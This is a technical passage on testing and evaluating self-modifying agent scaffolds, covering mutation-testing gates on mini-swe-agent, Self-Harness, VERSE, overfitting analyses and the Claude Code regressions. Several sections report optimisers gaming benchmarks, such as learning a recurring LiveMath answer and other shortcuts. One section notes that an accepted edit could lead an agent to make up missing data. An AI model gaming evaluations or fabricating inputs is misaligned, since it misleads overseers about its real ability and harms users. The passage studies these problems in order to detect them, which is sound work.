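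A bisection between versions 12 and 15 would never start, because neither version appears faulty. Version 14 probably never contained the fault, though someone reading the scores in order might credit revision 14 with repairing it. Version 13 was less accurate, slower and more expensive on average than version 12, so under SICA's selection rule it should not have been the starting point for version 14. Revision 14 also refined a code-search tool that version 12 had introduced. A recorded parent link would show which version it was built from.

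## Regression tests on a scaffold's own code: the mini-swe-agent experiment

A regression test can block a bad revision before it enters the lineage, whereas bisection finds it only afterwards. The test records something the accepted version does, such as the command its parser extracts from a particular reply, and fails if a later version does something different. Regression tests on a scaffold's code don't need to call the language model, so they take seconds and avoid most of the noise that makes whole runs hard to compare. But they only check behaviour that somebody wrote a test for, so the owner needs to know how much a suite of tests would miss.

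### Coverage and planted faults

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Running a line is not the same as checking its result, however. Suppose a scaffold picks the next command like this:

```
def get_command(reply):
    blocks = find_blocks(reply)
    if len(blocks) == 0:
        return "No command found"
    return blocks[0]
```

One test supplies a reply containing only the command `ls` and checks that the function returns `ls`. Another supplies a reply without a command and checks only that the function returns some text. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%.

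Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

| Mutant | Result with the two tests |
|---|---|
| `== 0` becomes `!= 0` | Killed, because the first test gets the message instead of `ls` |
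| `blocks[0]` becomes `blocks[-1]`, the last block | Survives, because neither reply has two blocks |
| The message becomes a different text | Survives, because the second test accepts any text |
| `== 0` becomes `<= 0` | Survives, because a list never has fewer than zero items |

The mutation score is 25%. Adding a reply with two blocks and checking the exact message would raise it to 75%. No test can kill the remaining mutant because it behaves exactly like the original, so even a perfect suite may score below 100%.

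*Test vs Mutant* (2026) names the two assumptions behind mutation testing. The competent programmer hypothesis is that real faults are mostly small departures from correct code, and the coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) supports the second assumption with an analysis of almost 15 million mutants and a set of past high-priority faults. Mutation testing on the changes that introduced those faults would have reported a surviving mutant that could have led developers to the bug.

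An owner learns much less from coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the suites had coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was only 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores.

### How TeSearch finds a small, strong suite

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, present TeSearch, a program that asks a language model for test suites and searches for one that is both strong and small. Size matters because the gate runs the suite on every revision, and a model may have to read the failures. If c is the coverage of a suite T and m its mutation score, then its quality is:

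hv(T) = c(T) × m(T)

TeSearch delivers the suite with the highest quality, or the smallest such suite if several tie.

Large suites have an advantage in a search for quality, so they would push out small ones that might still improve. TeSearch therefore groups suites into niches by size, and each suite competes only within its niche. The niches are centred on sizes about 22% apart, such as 18, 22 and 27 tests. The smallest target depends on the number of public functions and methods in the module, which discourages the model from packing every check into one test. The largest is about 2.2 times the number of tests the model writes when it isn't given a target.

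Language models often write more or fewer tests than requested. If a is the number requested and s the number written, TeSearch assumes that:

ln s = ln a + δ + noise

Here δ is the model's usual bias on this module. After each suite, TeSearch moves its estimate of δ part of the way towards the latest error, ln s − ln a, and divides the next target by e^δ. If the model usually writes 10% too many tests and the target is 20, TeSearch asks for 18. The remaining noise is about 10%, so even with this correction, a suite falls in the intended niche only about 68% of the time. TeSearch files each suite under its actual size and credits that niche with any improvement.

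The search starts with a few suites of unspecified size and then repeats four steps:

1. TeSearch chooses a target niche.
2. It selects two good existing suites, usually the nearest one below the target size and the nearest one above it.
3. The model receives both suites, the requested number of tests and the module's source code, with comments marking the lines that no test runs and the mutants that survive.
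4. TeSearch runs the new suite, measures its quality and files it.

To choose a niche k in the first step, TeSearch calculates a score:

score(k) = Σⱼ pⱼ(k) × (Qⱼ − λzⱼ) + b/√(nₖ + 1)

The term pⱼ(k) is the chance that a request aimed at niche k lands in niche j, and Qⱼ is the average recent improvement from suites that landed in niche j. The term zⱼ rises from 0 for the smallest niche to 1 for the largest. The last term favours niches that TeSearch has rarely aimed at, where nₖ is the number of attempts aimed at niche k and b is a constant. The size penalty λ stays at zero until the best suite reaches a set quality, so the search favours small suites only after it has found a strong one.

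Cheng and colleagues tested TeSearch on 129 Python modules, with 50 model calls per module. They scored the finished suites on mutants that the search had not used. With GPT-5.4, the suites killed 92.0% of these mutants with an average of 38.6 tests. The strongest competitor with that model, an evolutionary search program called OpenEvolve, killed 85.8% with 51.5 tests. Without TeSearch's correction for suite size, suites grew by 27 tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro but by only 1.5 with GPT-5.4.

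### Revisions of mini-swe-agent

The scaffold experiment used eight modules of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent. In the usage example from SWE-agent, the project behind mini-swe-agent, a developer creates an agent from three objects: the main loop, a client that calls the model, and an environment that runs commands. The eight modules cover these three parts as well as the parsers, message formatting, markers for cached text, and settings merging.

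GPT-5.4 wrote 64 revisions of each module from a list of 32 intents in 16 pairs. The two intents in a pair have the same goal and call for the same type of edit, but one preserves behaviour and the other changes it:

| Goal | Equivalent revision | Behaviour-changing revision |
|---|---|---|
| Save time | Cache a function that depends only on its arguments | Cache a function that reads the clock or a changing file |
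| Save tokens | Shorten long output to its start and end, with a marker | Keep only the start |
| Handle errors | Retry a call that is safe to repeat | Retry a call that has an extra effect each time |
| Tidy the code | Merge two identical branches | Merge two nearly identical branches and lose the difference |

The pairing makes the test harder, because the gate cannot pass by rejecting every cache or every retry. Some of the faults would be serious in use. One revision of the shell module checked for the agent's submission message only after a failed command, so a successful submission no longer ended the run. A revision of the text parser read the clock once at start-up and put the same time on every later observation.

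Two annotators checked whether each revision matched its intent. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The final set contained 217 behaviour-changing and 253 equivalent revisions.

The gate rejected a revision if it failed any test that the unmodified module had passed. The repository's own tests, written by mini-swe-agent's developers, rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions and none of the equivalent ones. The TeSearch suites rejected 59.9% and 4.0%, respectively. They took 3.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for the repository tests, and needed no model calls, whereas accepting revisions by task outcome requires running the whole agent.

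| What the module does | Detected by repository tests | Detected by TeSearch | False alarms by TeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's main loop | 9 of 17 (53%) | 10 of 17 (59%) | 2 of 41 |
| Runs shell commands | 18 of 25 (72%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 of 31 |
| Parses tool calls | 8 of 29 (28%) | 16 of 29 (55%) | 1 of 34 |
| Parses commands in text | 1 of 25 (4%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 1 of 35 |
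| Places cache markers | 5 of 29 (17%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 1 of 26 |
| Turns messages into plain text | 2 of 35 (6%) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 1 of 25 |
| Calls the model | 1 of 38 (3%) | 16 of 38 (42%) | 2 of 25 |
| Merges settings | 11 of 19 (58%) | 18 of 19 (95%) | 0 of 36 |

Cheng and colleagues explain that repository tests check whether a module does its job, whereas a suite built to kill mutants also checks details such as a separator, a default value or the type of error raised. They expect the largest differences in modules that parse the model's replies or prepare text for it to read. The results for the text parser and the message formatter fit this expectation, as TeSearch's detection rate was over 50 percentage points higher for both. The tool-call parser fits less well, because its gain of 28 points was smaller than the gain for the code that merges settings.

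TeSearch's own rates also vary widely, from 41% to 95%. Merging settings is probably easy to test because the result depends only on the input, while the model client involves retries, costs and an outside service. The mix of revisions also differed between modules. For the main loop, 41 of the 58 revisions were equivalent, compared with 25 of 63 for the model client. TeSearch caught only one more bad revision than the existing tests in the main loop, which controls everything else.

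Even the better suites missed two in five behaviour-changing revisions, although TeSearch's suites killed over 90% of mutants on the 129 benchmark modules. This is probably because a mutant alters existing code, while many of these revisions add something new. For example, a test that calls a function once will not reveal that a new cache returns an old value on the second call. A high mutation score is a reason to prefer one suite to another, but it overstates the share of real revisions that the suite would catch.

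### What passes over fifty revisions

Suppose an optimiser proposes 50 revisions and one in ten changes behaviour. If the measured rates apply to each revision, the average results are:

| | Repository tests | TeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing revisions that pass, of 5 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Equivalent revisions rejected, of 45 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Chance that all 5 behaviour-changing revisions are caught | 0.1% | 8% |

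The last row also assumes that the five outcomes are independent. They may not be, because an optimiser that repeats one type of edit can exploit the same gap in the suite each time. The average would then stay the same, but very good and very bad results would both be more likely.

Retries would make a behaviour change more likely to pass. If the optimiser submits three versions of one behaviour-changing idea, and each has an independent 59.9% chance of rejection, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%. An owner can reduce this risk by limiting retries or asking a person to read any revision that passes after a rejection.

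The repository column shows no false alarms in 253 revisions, but the true rate could still be about 1%. TeSearch's ten false alarms in 253 revisions are consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 7%.

### How far the evidence goes

The labels follow each revision's stated intent, and annotators checked them. The 512 original revisions were split evenly between the two classes, so the final counts mean that 39 behaviour-changing revisions were dropped, compared with 3 equivalent ones. The remaining changes were clear enough for people to confirm, so TeSearch might detect subtler changes less often. The labels could also make TeSearch look too strict, because if the annotators overlooked a change in a supposedly equivalent revision, rejecting it would have counted as a false alarm.

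The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from TeSearch's search method, because Cheng and colleagues compared its suites with repository tests but did not gate the same revisions with suites from OpenEvolve or an ordinary coding agent. Repository tests can be a weak baseline. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that human-written tests already in the repositories caught 5 of 29 real Python bugs. Tests from a language model caught 20, but the model had seen each bug's description and fix, which would not be available when gating new revisions.

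The gate also treats every change in behaviour as a fault. This is reasonable if a revision is meant only to save time or tidy the code, but the suite can't distinguish a better parser from a broken one. When an owner wants the behaviour to change, someone has to decide which tests to update.

#### Existing faults become expected behaviour

A suite generated from the current version may also record that version's bugs as expected behaviour. TeSearch's prompt requires every test to pass on the module as given and has the model work out the expected values by reading the source. When the prompt asks for a larger suite, it includes an instruction to repair failing tests by correcting the expected value. If a test fails because the module has a bug, following this instruction can replace the right value with the buggy one, so that the test no longer reveals the bug and instead fails when the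 bug is fixed.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this effect in three large Python projects. They planted faults in 145 past code changes, kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed, and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so after several later changes to the project. The faults were mutants, not natural bugs, so these percentages may differ in practice. TeSearch's instructions nevertheless create the same risk.

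Mutation scores do not reveal this problem, because they measure how well tests detect changes from the starting code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, coverage and mutation scores could help identify the models whose tests caught more real bugs. When they wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing did not apply because it requires a suite that passes on that code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

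In the mini-swe-agent experiment, TeSearch generated each suite once, from the unmodified module. An owner running a long loop would have to choose when to generate a new one. If the suite is regenerated after every accepted revision, any change the old suite missed becomes expected behaviour in the new one. It is safer to keep the suite from the anchor version and change individual tests only when somebody approves the new behaviour.

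#### Prompts need different tests

All the revisions changed Python code, and the experiment did not test the effect of a new prompt. A unit test can check that a function returns a particular prompt, but it would then fail on every rewording, good or bad, and would not show what the model would do differently. Replaying recorded replies would not show this either.

Researchers have begun to extend mutation testing to these parts. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes mutants that replace words in a prompt with synonyms, reorder its text or drop an instruction. The first two changes should make little difference to a well-designed agent, but the third should matter. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies 14 types of mutation to agents' instructions, permitted tools, restrictions and delegation of work. Testing 1,084 mutants of ten workflows took 29,601 agent executions. Mutation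 testing is therefore possible for prompts, but it takes much more computation than unit tests, which are practical as a gate because they take so little.

### Self-Harness: a regression check on whole tasks

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent improves its own scaffold while the model stays fixed. The loop checks for regressions on tasks instead of individual functions, so the check also covers prompts. The benchmark tasks are divided into two groups. The agent attempts the first group, and the system sorts its failures by the final error, the behaviour behind it and how the two are connected. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure. It never sees records from the second group.

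The gate runs the old and new scaffolds twice on both groups and adds up the passes. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes, it accepts an edit when:

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gains five passes in the first group but loses one in the second therefore fails, even though the total rises. By contrast, none of the five well-known systems listed in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) requires a measured check for lost abilities before keeping the lasting notes or rules that agents write for themselves.

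The final scaffolds scored higher on both groups in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The overall gains ranged from 3.5 percentage points for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified to 40.6 points for the same model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps. In the SWE-bench case, the second group improved from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra pass in 66 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call the second group "held-out", but it is not held out in the stricter sense of being used only to measure the result, because the gate also uses it to choose edits. Zhou and colleagues warn that using related tasks both to select updates and to report performance can make adaptation to the evaluator look like general progress.

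The rule also lets some edits pass by luck. The Terminal-Bench results imply groups of 43 and 21 tasks. If the noise is as assumed earlier and the two groups' results are independent, about 30% of edits with no effect would pass, as would about 5% of edits that lower the true success rate by five percentage points on both groups.

The rule can also miss regressions because it compares totals. An edit can break three tasks that used to work, repair three others and leave the total unchanged. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that gates based on an overall score keep edits that break solved items. Its stricter gate cut the regression rate from 36.5% to 0% on one benchmark. Self-Harness also merges all the edits that pass in a round, and its published algorithm does not test the combination against the parent before adopting it. Two edits that are harmless separately could conflict,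 and the weaker result would then become the baseline for the next round.

Finally, the check covers only behaviour the benchmark rewards. One accepted edit interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages and suggests that it is stuck in a loop, which could disrupt a long task that is going well. Another, written by Qwen3.5, instructs the agent to create a missing required file within one or two steps of a file-not-found error. In a benchmark, the missing file is often the output the agent was supposed to produce. But if it is a data file the user forgot to supply, the instruction could lead the agent to make up the data. The check would catch this only if its tasks included one with a missing input file, and the agent had previously handled that task correctly.

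## Scoring revisions on real tasks: the VERSE experiments

Unit tests cannot show how a model will react to a new prompt, so the tester has to run the whole agent on a task and see whether it succeeds. The same applies to many control-flow changes, such as adding an automatic reminder, because their effect also depends on how the model reacts. In a typical software task, the agent starts in a fresh container with a copy of a project and a bug report, and hidden tests grade its finished work as pass or fail.

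Such a run tests the prompt, parser, tools and model together, but it reduces perhaps a hundred steps to a single result, which may differ on the next run. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied how well an optimiser can improve a scaffold using this evidence, and whether trying out a draft before submitting it helps.

### The design

VERSE is an addition to existing scaffold optimisers. In the main experiments, one language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, revises the scaffold of an agent that runs on another, Qwen3.8-27B. The weights of both models stay fixed. Each of the six rounds works as follows:

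1. The optimiser reads the logs of the agent's training runs and drafts three candidate revisions.
2. The system runs the candidates on up to 12 training tasks and keeps the one with the best balance of fixed and broken tasks.
3. The new scaffold attempts the validation tasks. If a result differs from the parent's, the system repeats that task once and ignores a change that does not reproduce.
4. The optimiser can revise its own prompts, tools and notes before the next round.

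The winning candidate becomes the next starting point even if it scores below its parent on validation. To protect against a bad revision, the system ends by re-evaluating the two versions with the best validation scores and selecting the better one.

All the tasks come from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real GitHub issues:

| Set | Tasks | What the optimiser sees |
|---|---|---|
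| Training | 110, in Python | Full logs and results |
| Validation | 50, in Python | Scores, which tasks changed, and errors in the scaffold's code |
| Test | 108, in Python, from the March 2026 release | Nothing |
| Newer tasks | 107, in five languages, from the July 2026 release | Nothing |

The researchers excluded two test tasks and four newer ones because even the official solutions failed them.

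### Testing a diagnosis and a repair

Suppose an agent's test command fails and the agent later submits a faulty patch. To check whether the command contributed, the optimiser can use VERSE to replay the recorded commands in a fresh container and see whether the failure returns. It can then remove or replace the suspect command and replay the rest. If the failure disappears, the command probably mattered. Neither replay calls the agent's model. Finally, the optimiser can run the agent live with a draft scaffold on up to three tasks. VERSE counts a task as fixed only if the agent passes it twice.

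VERSE also shortens failed logs by searching for a few steps that reproduce the same failure. In a separate study of about 300 failed runs by another agent, the median run had 129 steps, and 8 were enough to reproduce the failure. The shortened run had to fail exactly the same tests as the original. In one example, the original run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. The researchers rejected two shortened versions that failed only 5 of those tests, then found 12 steps that reproduced all 14 failures.

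The study also tested how well a language model can find a fault by reading a run. The researchers planted single faults in successful runs and gave a model 1,354 of the runs that then failed. The model included the right fault type in its list of likely types 98.7% of the time, but named the exact step only 36.9% of the time.

The last component is a record of fixes and regressions. For each type of failure, it lists the training tasks that still fail in that way after each round, so the optimiser can check whether an earlier fix still works.

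### Fixes and regressions

Most repairs did not work. With each submission, the optimiser named the failing training tasks that it expected to fix, and only one in ten passed in the next training run. Running drafts in advance exposed many of these failures:

| Result of running a draft | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed a failing task | 17 |
| Passed only tasks that the current scaffold already solved | 30 |
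| Passed none of its tasks | 112 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Total | 170 |

Across 18 optimisation runs, revisions fixed a validation task 148 times and broke one 134 times. The net gain was only 14.

These counts exclude the half of observed changes that disappeared when the system repeated the task. The noise was this large even though the agent's model always chose the most likely token. Some of the remaining changes are probably noise too. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task both before and after a revision, half of the apparent changes will survive one repeat by luck.

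In the most successful run, a good repair also caused regressions. In round 1, the optimiser classified 79 failed training runs and found that 41 had used a copy of Python without the test framework. Its revision reduced this number to 2 and fixed three validation tasks, but broke two others. The optimiser then adopted a rule to test each draft on two failing tasks and one that already passed. The next revision repaired both regressions, fixed four more tasks and broke one.

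Optimisers that could revise their own procedures included an already solved task in 34 of 81 draft evaluations, compared with 2 of 89 for fixed optimisers. Their drafts fixed failing tasks at about the same rate, so they had mainly become better at checking whether a draft broke something that already worked.

### Self-modification with and without checks

In an earlier experiment, the researchers started with Meta-Harness, an existing optimiser that reads logs and scores. They let it modify itself, gave it a simple tool for running a draft on one training task, or did both.

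| Optimiser | Version chosen on validation | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting scaffold | 34.0% |
| Meta-Harness | Round 4 | 39.2% |
| With self-modification | Starting scaffold | 31.8% |
| With draft runs | Round 5 | 39.8% |
| With both | Round 6 | 41.1% |

With self-modification alone, no revision beat the starting scaffold on validation, so the 31.8% is a second measurement of that scaffold, which scored 34.0% in the first row.

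This run's logs contain a possible explanation for its failure. In round 1, the optimiser added code to rescue runs that stopped too early, but the scaffold rejected the code's output, which caused errors in 13 of the 50 validation runs. The optimiser did not discover this until round 2. It later added a cache that returned outdated output for repeated commands. By round 5, it had gone back to the starting scaffold plus one small tool. After the last round, it wrote in its own prompt that versions scored differently "for reasons I cannot see". The optimiser with both abilities tried its first draft on a real task before submitting it, and the revision it submitted caused no such errors on validation.

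This explanation is plausible, but each row comes from a single optimisation run. The validation scores are especially weak evidence because the same starting scaffold solved 20 of the 50 tasks in the run without checks and 17 in the run with them. The run with checks then improved to 20, which only equals the score that no revision beat in the run without checks. The difference is clearer in the test results, where the last version from the run without checks scored 31.8% and the last version from the run with checks scored 41.1%.

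### Why rereading a log has a limit

Wang, Ge and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for running drafts. Suppose a tool call failed because of either a timeout or wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability of a timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. If P₁(y) and P₂(y) are the probabilities of finding evidence y under the two causes, the overlap between them is:

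β₀ = Σ √(P₁(y) × P₂(y)), summed over every possible y

The overlap is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both causes, and 0 if it always identifies the right one. Each new check j has a similar overlap, ρⱼ. Let pₙ be the lowest achievable probability of choosing the wrong repair after n checks. The theorem gives an upper limit:

pₙ ≤ ½ × β₀ × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

Checks that only analyse the old evidence again add no information about the cause. In that case, however many there are:

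pₙ ≥ λ(1 − λ)β₀²

For example, suppose the two causes are equally likely, and the log contains an empty reply after 60% of timeouts and 40% of calls with wrong arguments. Then β₀ is about 0.98 and the floor is 24%. The best guess from the log is wrong 40% of the time, and rereading the log does not help.

Suppose the optimiser runs a draft with a longer time limit. The draft passes 80% of the time if the cause was a timeout and 10% of the time otherwise. Combining this result with the log reduces the error to 15%, below the lowest error that rereading can achieve. A second run reduces it to 11.5%.

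The theorem describes the best possible decision, and a real optimiser can do worse. It also assumes two known causes with known repairs and gives no estimate of how ambiguous real logs are. The planted faults suggest that a fault's location is often unclear from the logs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Choosing between two finished scaffolds takes far more runs than testing one repair. Suppose the old version solves 35% of tasks and the new one 40%, and each runs once on its own random sample of tasks. The owner wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Each version then needs about this many runs:

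n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many runs. With 50 runs of each version, the chance of detecting the five-point difference is about 8%.

Some of the variation arises because one sample contains harder tasks than the other. Running both versions on the same tasks and applying McNemar's test removes this. The saving depends on how many tasks give different results:

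| New version fixes | New version breaks | Results differ on | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 47% | 1,470 |
| 15% | 10% | 25% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 470 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 310 |

The net gain is five points in every row. In the first row, knowing whether the old version solved a task does not help predict whether the new one will, so pairing saves no work. In the third row, pairing cuts the work by about two-thirds. Noisy tasks reduce this benefit because an unchanged agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

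Few benchmarks have 470 tasks, so testers often repeat a smaller set. Running 108 tasks four or five times gives about the same number of runs. Repetition reduces noise on those tasks but cannot show how the versions would compare on others. An owner who tests many revisions also needs a stricter threshold, since some will look better by luck.

VERSE's best scaffold scored 42.3% on the test tasks and the best one from an existing optimiser scored 39.2%, averaged over three evaluations each. That 3.1-point lead is not much larger than the 2.2-point difference between the two measurements of the starting scaffold. On the newer tasks, VERSE's scaffold led by 37.7% to 29.3%, which is harder to attribute to noise.

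The optimisation process also varies from run to run. With a different pair of models, the researchers ran VERSE and four existing optimisers three times each from scratch. HarnessX, one of the four, produced scaffolds that scored 26.5%, 27.8% and 30.9% on the test tasks, while VERSE's scored 32.4%, 33.0% and 33.0%. These repeated results are better evidence for VERSE than a single high score would be. However, VERSE had more resources. In the main experiment, its runs took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as those of the optimisers it was added to.

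### Gains that do not carry over

A real gain on the tasks used in the search can disappear on other tasks. This is overfitting, and rerunning the same tasks will not reveal it. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), the optimiser AHE raised the score on 50 search tasks from 54% to 63%, but the published totals imply a gain of only about three points on the benchmark's other 450 tasks. A more constrained method gained 12 points on the search tasks and about nine on the others.

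Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, add that a search makes many attempts at each task, which can raise the score without improving the scaffold. They gave several methods five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the tasks' own tests as feedback, and averaged the results over three models. The starting scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt, and the evolved scaffolds solved 69.7%. When a success in any of the five rounds counted, the evolved scaffolds reached 79.0%, compared with 82.0% for five independent attempts with the starting scaffold.

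They then evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, selected the best using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, with changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for the three models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency to overfit, but the evidence that the method achieved little is stronger than the evidence that it overfitted badly. Two runs on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points, and in the earlier experiment the evolved scaffolds had gained only 2.1 points even on the tasks used to evolve them.

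The results were better when the optimiser adapted a scaffold to one long game at a time, without needing it to work on other games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with this method and 43.3 when it kept a fixed scaffold and refined its play.

#### Separating overfitting from extra attempts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain into parts. They give the starting scaffold as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. They also disable any benchmark-specific shortcuts they can find in the evolved scaffold. If S is the score on the search tasks:

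extra computation = S(start with more computation) − S(start)

overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(start with more computation)

The VERSE experiments covered 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser. A paired bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the tasks and recalculates the difference in scores, showed significant gains in 21 of them. In those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. An analysis agent looks for the shortcuts that count as overfitting and a person reviews its proposals, so the overfitting figure leaves out any shortcuts that both miss.

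Some shortcuts also work on held-out tasks. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, one recurring answer was correct in 21 of the 35 search questions, and all three optimisers learned to choose it. On the test set, a small model with an evolved scaffold got all 53 questions with that option right, but only 22 of the other 71. Ordinary held-out scoring would have counted this as a successful transfer.

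The average depends heavily on the benchmark. Ding and colleagues found overfitting in only one of the five significant results on SWE-bench, whose tasks are similar to VERSE's. But two scaffolds evolved on SWE-bench performed worse than the starting scaffold on held-out tasks, even though no overfitting was detected in them. Finding no overfitting is therefore weak evidence that a gain will carry over to new tasks.

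#### Whose ability the gain depends on

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), Lin, Wu and colleagues avoid one source of overfitting by scoring each task before the optimiser can learn from it. They tested seven models as optimisers on three benchmarks. The average gains from the best and worst optimisers differed by at most 3.1 points. Gains varied more with the choice of model using the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Qwen3-32B often failed to load the new instructions or stopped following them during long tasks.

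An owner should score a scaffold again after changing the model. In the VERSE experiments, ten evolved scaffolds showed an average gain close to zero when moved to two new models. One exception was a scaffold with a file-editing tool that avoided shell-quoting errors. The tool fixed a mechanical problem that the new model also had, whereas many of the other edits responded to the old model's habits.

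#### How far separate task sets help

To address overfitting, VERSE keeps the test tasks out of the search and adds newer tasks in other programming languages. On the newer tasks, the scaffolds selected from existing optimisers scored within two points of the starting scaffold, while those from the full version of VERSE scored 2.8 to 10.3 points higher. This is evidence that the gains transfer between programming languages, but all these tasks involve repairing a GitHub project. On Terminal-Bench, which has different kinds of tasks, some scaffolds scored well below the starting scaffold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly reports gains on related tasks but no clear gain on unrelated ones.

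The validation set gives weaker protection, because its results guide later edits. Wang, Ge and colleagues derive a limit on how far validation scores can overstate performance on average. If there are m validation tasks, T rounds and F possible sequences of feedback, the expected excess is at most:

√((ln F + ln(T + 1)) / 2m)

With 50 tasks, if the optimiser received only the number solved after each of six evaluations, there would be 51⁶ possible sequences of scores. The formula would then allow an excess of up to about 50 percentage points. The real excess is probably much smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that, so the final measurement still needs held-out tasks.

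Validation is still useful for choosing a version. In *HarnessX* (2026), the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 63.6% in round 3 and fell to 50.9% by round 5. An owner who automatically kept the last version would have lost most of the gain.

### Edits to Claude Code that passed internal tests

Users of a deployed product bring tasks that its developers did not choose. The prompt line that lowered Claude Code's quality had passed weeks of internal tests. According to Anthropic, the line also limited most final replies to 100 words, and it reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each edit separately could miss such an interaction.

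Engineers later found the 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears with both models. If 3% means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it with separate samples and the same error rates as before would take about 2,900 runs of each version.

The bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning was hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A benchmark that runs each task without a break would never trigger it. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds.

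The internal tests had correctly shown that the lower default reasoning effort gave slightly worse results, but pass rates could not have measured how much delay users would tolerate for better ones.

It took time to identify the causes from user reports because the three changes reached different users at different times. Their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which at first was hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

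Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. A gradual release lets developers compare two versions on far more sessions than a benchmark has tasks, but most real sessions have no hidden tests to grade the result.

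## Statistical certificates over many revisions

The sample sizes calculated for VERSE assume a single comparison whose size the tester fixes in advance. They therefore don't suit a gradual release, which produces results day by day, or an improvement loop, in which every revision must be judged. If a tester applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate to 100 harmless revisions, about five will fail, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

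Checking the results while runs accumulate also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a tester plans 500 runs of each version, checks after every 50 and stops at the first significant difference. The risk of wrongly flagging one harmless revision then rises from 5% to about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the tester can keep running and checking forever. Early checks are still useful because they let the tester stop after 50 runs if a version is clearly broken, instead of running it 450 more times. Anytime-valid tests allow such checks because their error limit holds however often the tester checks and whenever the tester stops.

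### Betting against a revision

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to refute, here that the new version is at least as good as the old one. An e-value is the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against this claim at odds that are fair if the two versions are equally good. If the claim is true, the bettor cannot expect to make a profit, so a large e-value is evidence against the claim.

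Suppose both versions attempt the same randomly drawn tasks and, as in McNemar's test, the tester keeps only those with different results. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is equally likely to be one that only the old version solved or one that only the new version solved. The bettor stakes 40% of the current wealth on the old version each time:

- If only the old version solves the task, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4.
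- If only the new version solves it, the wealth is multiplied by 0.6.

The average multiplier is ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the new version is better, the average is below 1.

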